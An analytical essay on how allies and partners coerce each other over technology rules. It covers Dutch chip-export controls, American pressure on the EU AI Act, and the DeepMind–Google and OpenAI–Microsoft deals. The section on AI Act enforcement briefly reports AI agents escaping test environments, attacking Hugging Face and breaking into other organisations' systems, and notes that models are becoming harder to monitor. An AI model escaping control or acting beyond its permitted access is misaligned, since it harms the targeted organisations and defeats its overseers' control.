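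The threat is also out of proportion to what the Dutch would be defending, so Schelling's point about threats too large to be believed applies. They would be putting most of ASML's business at risk to protect the fifth that comes from China. ASML may even be able to replace some of that fifth by selling the machines to other customers, since it expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

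A more modest option is to refuse to cooperate and make Washington enforce the rules alone. This worked in 1982, after the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts that the precedent fits, because European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply and had little warning of the order. By contrast, the MATCH Act follows years of talks and mainly threatens the revenue of particular companies.

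The Dutch would have a better chance with the rest of the European Union behind them. France and the European Commission have objected to the bill, and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But in private he urged ministers to keep a low profile to avoid provoking Washington. In June, Sjoerdsma wrote in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026) that European law offers ways to soften the effects of foreign extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using them. If the EU forbade ASML to obey the American restrictions, the company would have to break either European or American law.

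ASML may face that choice with China in any case. Beijing adopted decrees this year that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. It also plans to list organisations that help enforce other countries' extraterritorial laws.

Both powers press the Netherlands because ASML has so few competitors. If a dozen countries made immersion machines, Washington would gain little by persuading the Dutch to stop selling them, since China could buy them elsewhere. The lack of other suppliers makes Dutch cooperation valuable, but it also makes the power to compel that cooperation valuable. According to IO+, FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV lithography the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control.

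The Dutch position weakened because American law changed. ASML's technical lead does not explain it, since the company had no rival in EUV machines in 2019 and has none now. In 2019 the United States could not block the sale on its own, so its Secretary of State had to persuade the Dutch prime minister. Once the United States could restrict the machines without Dutch consent, a Dutch refusal no longer guaranteed that ASML could keep selling them. The Dutch then had a reason to adopt restrictions they might not have chosen, because ASML could lose the sales either way and a Dutch rule at least left licensing to the Dutch government.

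## The European Union's AI rules under American pressure

The European Union's AI Act applies to the companies that develop the leading AI models, most of which are American. In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the EU to pause the law. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions on hiring and loans, by more than a year. But it kept the model developers' duties and began enforcing them on schedule in August 2026. It is not clear that American pressure caused the postponement, because many European companies and governments wanted it too.

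### What the law requires

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One part covers general-purpose AI models, the legal term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, their providers have had to keep documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

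Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among the dangers. Providers must also monitor their models after release, report serious incidents and let outside experts test the models.

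A separate part of the Act covers high-risk systems. Its rules depend on what people use AI for, so they apply to many companies that have never trained a large model, including makers of medical devices and sellers of recruitment software.

The Code of Practice sets out in detail how model providers can meet their duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission, the EU's executive, has promised to place more trust in signatories and to send other companies more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

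### What each side depends on

Europe buys most of its advanced AI models and much of its cloud computing from American companies. It also sells a great deal to the United States and relies on it for defence through NATO. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, considers European models the most important remedy because they would keep Europe from having to depend on American and Chinese ones. Europeans experienced the risk of this dependence in June 2026, when they lost access to American models.

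The EU still has far more leverage than New Zealand or the Netherlands had alone. Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* points out that the EU's market of 450 million consumers pushes large technology companies to follow European standards worldwide. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, is sceptical about regulating AI from abroad. One difficulty is that the AI Act's harshest penalty, removing a model from the European market, would also deprive European businesses that use it.

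### The letter against the code

In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose it. The letter is not public, but according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, the mission called the draft excessively burdensome. A person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that the mission also asked the EU to suspend the phased introduction of the whole AI Act unless the EU addressed American concerns.

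The Commission had planned to publish the code by 2 May but missed that date. An official in its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, blamed requests for a longer consultation. Kroet reports in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that the official saw no sign of American companies pulling back since Trump's return to power. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, thought the companies had too much influence and accused them of pressing the Commission to weaken the text.

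The Commission published the code in July 2025, shortly before the duties for model providers took effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it in full, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said in February that it would not.

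These signatures made it harder for Washington to call the code unworkable, since most of the companies it was defending had accepted it. Signing was also in the companies' interest, because they would have to comply with the Act anyway and could expect closer scrutiny if they didn't sign. It is hard to tell whether the letter changed the final text, since about a thousand participants were asking for changes at the same time.

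### Tariffs and the two other digital laws

Most American threats since then have concerned two other European laws, neither of which is mainly about AI. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts the ways the largest technology companies can use their market power, such as favouring their own services in search results. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act against illegal and dangerous content. In February 2025 Trump ordered his trade officials to scrutinise both laws. Mondaq estimates that American companies spend up to $50 billion a year complying with them, but this figure is based on an assumption that compliance takes 2 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

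In July 2025 the EU and the United States reached a trade truce at Turnberry in Scotland. It did not settle the argument over technology rules, and American tariffs of 50 per cent on European steel and aluminium remained. On 24 November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made lower metal tariffs conditional on the EU weakening its Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, called this "blackmail", according to *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary published by the European Council on Foreign Relations.

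The Commission refused. Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reports that its trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said in December that the EU had adopted its rules democratically and would protect its "tech sovereignty". European leaders expected the pressure to continue, and in February 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, predicted that the United States would attack Europe over digital regulation in the coming months, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). The article also quotes David Sacks, a White House official, who compared the DSA to a "digital speed trap" for American companies.

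In March the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, asked for new talks on digital rules just before the European Parliament voted on the trade deal. Andreas Schwab, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the DMA, answered that the law was already in force and was not an opening offer in a trade negotiation, according to N1's *Bruxellesu prekipjelo?* The Parliament attached conditions to the deal. Under a later, milder version of these conditions, the deal expires in December 2029, and the EU can suspend it if the United States has not carried out its side by the end of 2026.

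The dispute escalated in July 2026. American lawmakers were already urging Trump to investigate the DMA and DSA under Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs against countries found to trade unfairly (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). The Commission then fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation on 24 July (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He was also considering a tariff (Ingham, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, 2026). Four months later he had apparently not formally opened the investigation, since *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in Townhall, was still urging him to do so.

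| Date | American step | European law at issue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter against the draft code, with a request to suspend implementation | AI Act | The EU published the code in July 2025 and kept its timetable for model providers |
| November 2025 | Lutnick links steel and aluminium tariffs to digital rules | DMA and DSA | The Commission refused |
| March 2026 | Puzder asks for talks on digital rules | DMA and DSA | Senior members of the European Parliament objected |
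| July 2026 | Trump announces a trade investigation | Mainly the DMA | Apparently no formal investigation by late November |

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick's demand, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The proposal would have delayed them until technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, or until a final deadline if those were late. The Parliament and the member states replaced this arrangement with fixed dates, and the member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

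| Part of the AI Act | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | No longer directly under the Act; the Commission can add requirements under the machinery law |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Existing systems have until 2 December 2026 |
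| AI-generated sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | New ban from December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | Kept; they have applied since August 2025 |
| Enforcement against those providers | Kept; it began on 2 August 2026 |

Besides conceding a delay, the EU took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. In other industries with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may now limit the Act where its requirements duplicate existing ones. But the AI Office kept its powers over general-purpose models and gained clearer authority over products that a provider builds on its own model, which would normally include a chatbot sold by the company that trained its underlying model.

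### Explaining the delay

The main evidence for American coercion is the April 2025 letter requesting a pause, sent seven months before the Commission proposed one. European officials also presented the Omnibus to their American counterparts on the day Lutnick made his demand, and ECFR describes the package as one of several attempts to appease Washington.

However, the EU's choice of which rules to postpone does not fit this explanation well. The letter was mainly about the code for model providers, and most of the leading providers are American, but the EU kept that part of the law on schedule. It postponed the high-risk rules, which also bind many European companies. Lutnick's threat cannot have prompted the proposal, because it came afterwards and concerned other laws. American officials may have made earlier threats in private, and the Commission may have hoped to please them without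 being asked again, but neither would explain why it would delay the rules that mattered less to them.

Pressure for simpler rules was also building in Europe before Trump returned to office. In a September 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, named heavy regulation as one reason Europe was falling behind. That October the leaders of the EU's member states asked its institutions to respond to the report, and in November they called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. The AI Act would probably have attracted attention from this campaign whoever was in the White House.

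*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that several business representatives asked for the high-risk rules to start later, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for a delay. Two telecommunications associations wanted an even longer postponement than the Commission had offered. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, asked for the fixed dates that the final law contains. It also wanted another six months for companies to mark AI-generated content, but the EU shortened the Commission's proposed grace period. Because American companies lobbied alongside European ones, it is hard to separate domestic pressure from foreign pressure.

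The Commission's own explanation was that Europe was not ready, because the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities meant to supervise them were both late. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to meet general legal requirements, at a higher cost than the Commission had expected.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the debate puts too much blame on standards. She explains in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (Caroli, 2025) that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The Act does need national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had not appointed them. She also points out that the Commission's plan to wait for standards would have given companies that wanted more time a reason to delay the standards. The fixed dates removed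 most of that incentive.

Unreadiness best explains the postponement of the high-risk rules, because the law would have been hard to apply in August 2026 without regulators, even if everyone had supported it. But it doesn't explain the rest of the package. The Commission also proposed to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which was unrelated to the late standards. It estimated that companies could save up to €430 million a year, €223 million of it from this change. The European campaign against red tape explains this change better. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but the public record does not show that it was decisive.

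### Whether concessions invite more demands

ECFR argues that the Omnibus weakened Europe's position, whatever the motives behind it. By presenting regulation as a cause of Europe's lag in innovation, the Commission accepted the central American complaint, and Lutnick promptly asked for more. ECFR says the Trump administration treats each concession as a reason to push harder. Something similar seems to have happened with European laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains. The EU had already narrowed them under pressure from businesses, and the United States said this did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

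This sequence of events is weaker evidence than it appears for Schelling's warning that a concession can make earlier firmness look like a fraud. American officials had been attacking the DMA and DSA since at least February 2025, so Lutnick would probably have made his demand without the Omnibus. The EU then refused to change those two laws, and American officials kept making demands. American pressure that followed both concessions and refusals is difficult to attribute to the concessions.

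Supporters of the Omnibus think Europe needed to fix its rules anyway. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the Omnibus a step forward but added that simpler rules would not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Even ECFR accepts that European companies lose time and money to overlapping obligations, but it doubts that regulation is the main problem. It points to barriers between national markets and to European savings and skilled workers going abroad, problems that Draghi's report also analysed.

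The benefits are uncertain too. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying that its amendments were technical. Consumer groups and data protection authorities objected to several of them, and Caroli doubted that the amendments would make compliance much easier.

One drawback of the Omnibus is that the EU received nothing from the United States in return. The EU could have withheld the delay until Washington lowered its metal tariffs, but that would have undermined its argument that European laws are not negotiable in trade talks, which it also used to defend the DMA and DSA. It would therefore have found it awkward to change the AI Act for its own reasons and also bargain with it.

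### The first months of enforcement

Until August 2026 the Commission could only talk to model providers about compliance. It can now demand documents, give experts access to a model's source code to evaluate the model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

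The powers took effect soon after an incident of the kind the Act is meant to prevent. In mid-July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Mätzler is more likely to be right because his firm represents model providers. Virkkunen announced the requests on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the difference. She later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones, were asked about safety, and about twenty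 others about copyright and training data.

The safety requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. When reporters raised the summer's incidents on 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would say little except that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

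In October the AI Office questioned the two companies about those incidents, and lawyers began to dispute whether the Act applied (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, and these were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the narrower reading prevailed, the Commission would have little power over models before their release, when some of the most serious accidents have happened.

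Virkkunen sent both companies further questions on 6 November. She asked how many incidents had taken place, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Officially, it says only that it is assessing their answers.

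### Too few people to check

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but only 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the safety team, which evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the 72 in the two teams.

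The office has some advantages over other European regulators. It deals with model providers directly, whereas the EU's privacy law is enforced by 27 national authorities that vary in staffing and energy. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. There are about ten such companies, so its staff can probably read and question what they submit. Testing the companies' claims is a much bigger job, and Virkkunen herself has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate.

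The office currently depends heavily on what companies tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission learned of some cases from the press and did not have a full picture. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Danish foreign minister had a similar problem in 1995, when he had to rely on the US government to find out whether there had been nuclear weapons in Greenland. The EU is in a better position because it can legally demand answers and punish false ones, but it still needs enough experts to recognise which answers are false.

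In November, several research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell asked European leaders to address this weakness. They wanted the EU to build its own capacity to verify things like how much computing power a company has used, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary.

### Enforcing a law under threat

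The AI Act is well protected against repeal. Only the Parliament and the member states can change it, and the Omnibus took them more than seven months even though both wanted it. Enforcement is much less protected, because the Commission decides whether to open a case. If it held back for fear of tariffs, the law would stay in force and outsiders might never learn why the Commission had not acted. The Commission also prefers informal talks to formal measures as a first step, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Talks can fix problems quickly, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Commission is being patient or is afraid of tariffs.

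The Google fine suggests that the Commission will act despite American threats. It imposed the fine eight months after Lutnick's ultimatum and began questioning American AI companies within weeks of Trump's warning that Europe would pay "a very big price". But so far it has only asked questions under the AI Act, and formal proceedings would be a more serious step. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned in August that the new powers could add to the tension with American companies.

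Retaliation is also a poor reason not to enforce the AI Act if the tariffs are coming anyway. In a separate Section 301 case, American trade officials have concluded that European industrial policy creates unfair excess capacity in manufacturing. They propose tariffs of up to 15 per cent on EU goods, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026). The refusal condition from the first section should count only the additional punishment for enforcing the Act, not tariffs imposed for other reasons. But the rates are still negotiable, so Washington could link them to digital rules, as it did with steel and aluminium tariffs.

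American politics has become somewhat more favourable to the EU. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. The Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees a chance to discuss global AI rules with them. Virkkunen has noted that several American states are also investigating the incidents, which makes it harder to present the European inquiry as an attack on American business. But Trump can still pursue a trade investigation without Congress, which is partly why Townhall recommended one to him.

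The Act also allows a less confrontational outcome than a fine. During an inquiry, a company can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph thinks this could produce real improvements without years of litigation if the commitments are specific. He compares the AI Office's position with early DSA enforcement, when the Commission opened proceedings against X and other platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. If the Commission delays its decision on OpenAI and Anthropic until January, the proceedings could begin in the same month as the American hearings on the new tariffs, which start on 25 January 2027.

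## DeepMind with Google, and OpenAI with Microsoft

When Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. OpenAI took money and computing power from Microsoft in 2019 under a contract that would limit Microsoft's rights once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work. Little is left of these terms. DeepMind gave up trying to become more independent in 2021, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft ended the AGI clause in April 2026. In each case, the dominant partner owned the lab or paid most of its bills.

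### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind. The lab needed money and computers for its research, but other companies wanted its scientists, and Facebook was reportedly interested in buying it too. Its founders could therefore ask for more than a good price. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby about his book on DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, calls safety a formal condition of the sale.

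The companies never published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the military ban covered only what DeepMind had built by 2014 or everything it would build later. DeepMind also declined to say who sat on the ethics board. Even a clearly worded ban would have been difficult to enforce, because Google presumably owed its promise to the people who sold DeepMind, and the founders among them now worked for Google. The promise therefore had the weakness that Schelling saw in contracts.

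### The talks on independence

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get a safer arrangement. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), one of their ideas was a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He added that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

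The Verge identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly the company's highest review body. The account of the talks comes from unnamed people who knew about them. DeepMind told The Verge only that it had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that it had kept its operational autonomy.

Google had an obvious reason to refuse because it funded the lab. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of the lab's debts that year. No other source of income came close to replacing this support. Mallaby says Hassabis secretly set up a hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat Jim Simons, a famously successful investor. If it had succeeded, the fund might have given the lab money of its own.

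The formula from the first section shows how much the sale weakened DeepMind's bargaining position. Suppose that Google and DeepMind can create value of 100 together, that Google could get 20 without DeepMind, and that a rival buyer would have given DeepMind 50. DeepMind's share is then 65. After the sale the founders can still resign, but the software and most of the staff stay behind. If leaving is worth 10 to them and Google would keep 60 without them, their share falls to 25. The founders had the most leverage before they signed, when they knew less about what the technology would become.

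In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. Alba and Love (2023) describe the merger in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis gained influence by running the combined unit, but there was no longer a separate lab that could become independent. He told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, because competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone.

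Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its best-known limit on military work in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract expire and published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

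In February 2025 Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with a general promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post explaining the new approach, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis thus publicly supported ending a limit much like the one he had reportedly asked for in 2014. He may have changed his mind about military work, or thought he had more influence by staying.

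Under the old list, employees could check a proposed contract against a fixed rule. Under the new wording, Google's managers weigh the benefits and risks of each project. Nobody outside the company had any right to stop the change, since Google had made the pledge on its own and was free to rewrite it.

DeepMind's employees have objected repeatedly. In 2024, nearly 200 signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of the London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the dropped pledge. Management has still continued to seek military work, and Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. Axios reported in August that a "groundswell of pushback" from DeepMind employees and several prominent departures preceded Hassabis's move. Some people at the company blamed low morale for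 part of a months-long delay to Google's next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

In 2018 Google gave up a contract that was small for a company of its size. By 2025 governments had become important customers for AI, and Google's competitors also wanted their contracts. Staff protests may therefore have hurt Google as much as they did in 2018 and still failed, because giving in would have meant losing more business.

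### OpenAI's need for computing power

OpenAI's founders discussed who should control dangerous technology before they set up the lab as a nonprofit in December 2015. That October, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The proposal appears in emails from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. Musk's side chose many of the exhibits to support its case, but they still give an unusually detailed picture of a lab bargaining with its main supplier.

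At first OpenAI could make the cloud companies compete for its business. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, OpenAI was getting $50 million worth of computing from Amazon for $10 million in 2016, and Microsoft won it over by donating $50 million worth over three years. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, so OpenAI went to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI).

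By 2019 the two companies needed each other more. OpenAI needed more money than donations could provide, and had created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. Scott had looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models and was "very, very worried". Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, with a commercial licence to its technology. Google's spending on DeepMind had raised the amount OpenAI needed from someone else. In 2020 Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise".

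Microsoft also got a veto that few outsiders knew about. Major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure, required the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. It could therefore block a restructuring even though it had no seat on OpenAI's board.

### A clause about a distant event

The 2019 partnership covered only what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI if OpenAI built it. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter has nearly the same wording. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described AGI differently, as a system that could master any field to the level of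 a world expert and master more fields than any one human.

The clause would have left the most powerful technology with a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity. It didn't require anyone to test AGI, delay it or keep it off the market. Its value for safety therefore depended on OpenAI's nonprofit board being more careful than Microsoft and staying in control of OpenAI.

Microsoft gave up little by agreeing to the clause in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Suppose Microsoft values its access to AGI at 100 and sees a 5 per cent chance of losing it during the contract. Its expected loss from the clause is 5. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the expected loss is 50, and Microsoft has a strong reason to renegotiate. A lab can most easily obtain a limit on a future technology while its partner doubts that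 the technology will arrive, but the limit comes under the most pressure when it begins to matter.

The definition was also open to dispute, and OpenAI alone could decide whether its systems met it. Observers saw this power as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). According to The Information, the companies dealt with this problem in a 2023 agreement, which said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (Willison, 2026).

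This test was much harder for OpenAI to abuse, but it no longer had much to do with safety. A system that could do most human jobs, or help someone build a weapon, would not count as AGI unless it could also make enough money. Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

The partners also agreed to review new models together. Microsoft says in a document on its safety practices that the two companies set up procedures for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, well before any law required them to. They defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. They applied the process to several models, including GPT-4.

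Microsoft apparently ran at least one test without the joint board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice.

The Next Web reports that Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, gave a different account at the Musk trial. She testified that Altman had falsely claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to launch in India without safety board review. GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after the reported Bing test, so the two accounts may describe separate incidents. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations about Altman's conduct.

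If the New Yorker's account is right, the joint board failed because Microsoft had both the model and the search engine. OpenAI could withhold its approval but not prevent the test. OpenAI was also negotiating for as much as $10 billion, which made it a bad time to start a quarrel. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, testified that Altman had told her the company needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming. If McCauley's account is right, the danger to the review process came from OpenAI's own chief executive, and a tougher contract with Microsoft would not have helped.

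OpenAI's board was often poorly placed to notice such things. McCauley and another member, Helen Toner, learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media.

### The board against Microsoft and the staff

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It did not consult Microsoft, which heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman. The board was within its legal rights, since its duty was to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors.

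Within a day and a half, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. It estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the shares they would lose. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him remained on the new board. Fortune (2023) observed during the crisis that Microsoft had far more leverage than OpenAI's other backers, even without a board seat.

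A threat by staff to leave usually helps a lab stand up to its owner, because the owner would lose what it paid for. At OpenAI it had the opposite effect. The employees could move to Microsoft, the lab's biggest investor, without giving up their work or their money, so they directed their threat at the board members who were supposed to put safety before profit. Those directors also had the power to declare AGI. After that week, they or their successors would probably have expected a similar revolt if they had declared it against the wishes of Altman, the staff and Microsoft.

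Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Altman asked its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about candidates, and Nadella and Scott rejected some of them. GeekWire, reporting later on Nadella's testimony, identified two of these as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. Nadella said that he objected because of their ties to competitors and that OpenAI could have ignored him. His objections were not about safety, but the people he was vetting would oversee a nonprofit that was meant to be independent of Microsoft.

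### The end of the AGI clause

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to unwind its capped-profit structure and turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Microsoft could block the change, and a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025.

The two companies settled in October 2025. Microsoft approved the conversion and received a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Under the rewritten AGI clause, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

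The panel would have decided little, a point that people who debated it tended to overlook. A verified declaration of AGI would have ended revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. But Microsoft would have kept the models "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not explain. The clause had already lost its original purpose of keeping AGI out of an investor's hands.

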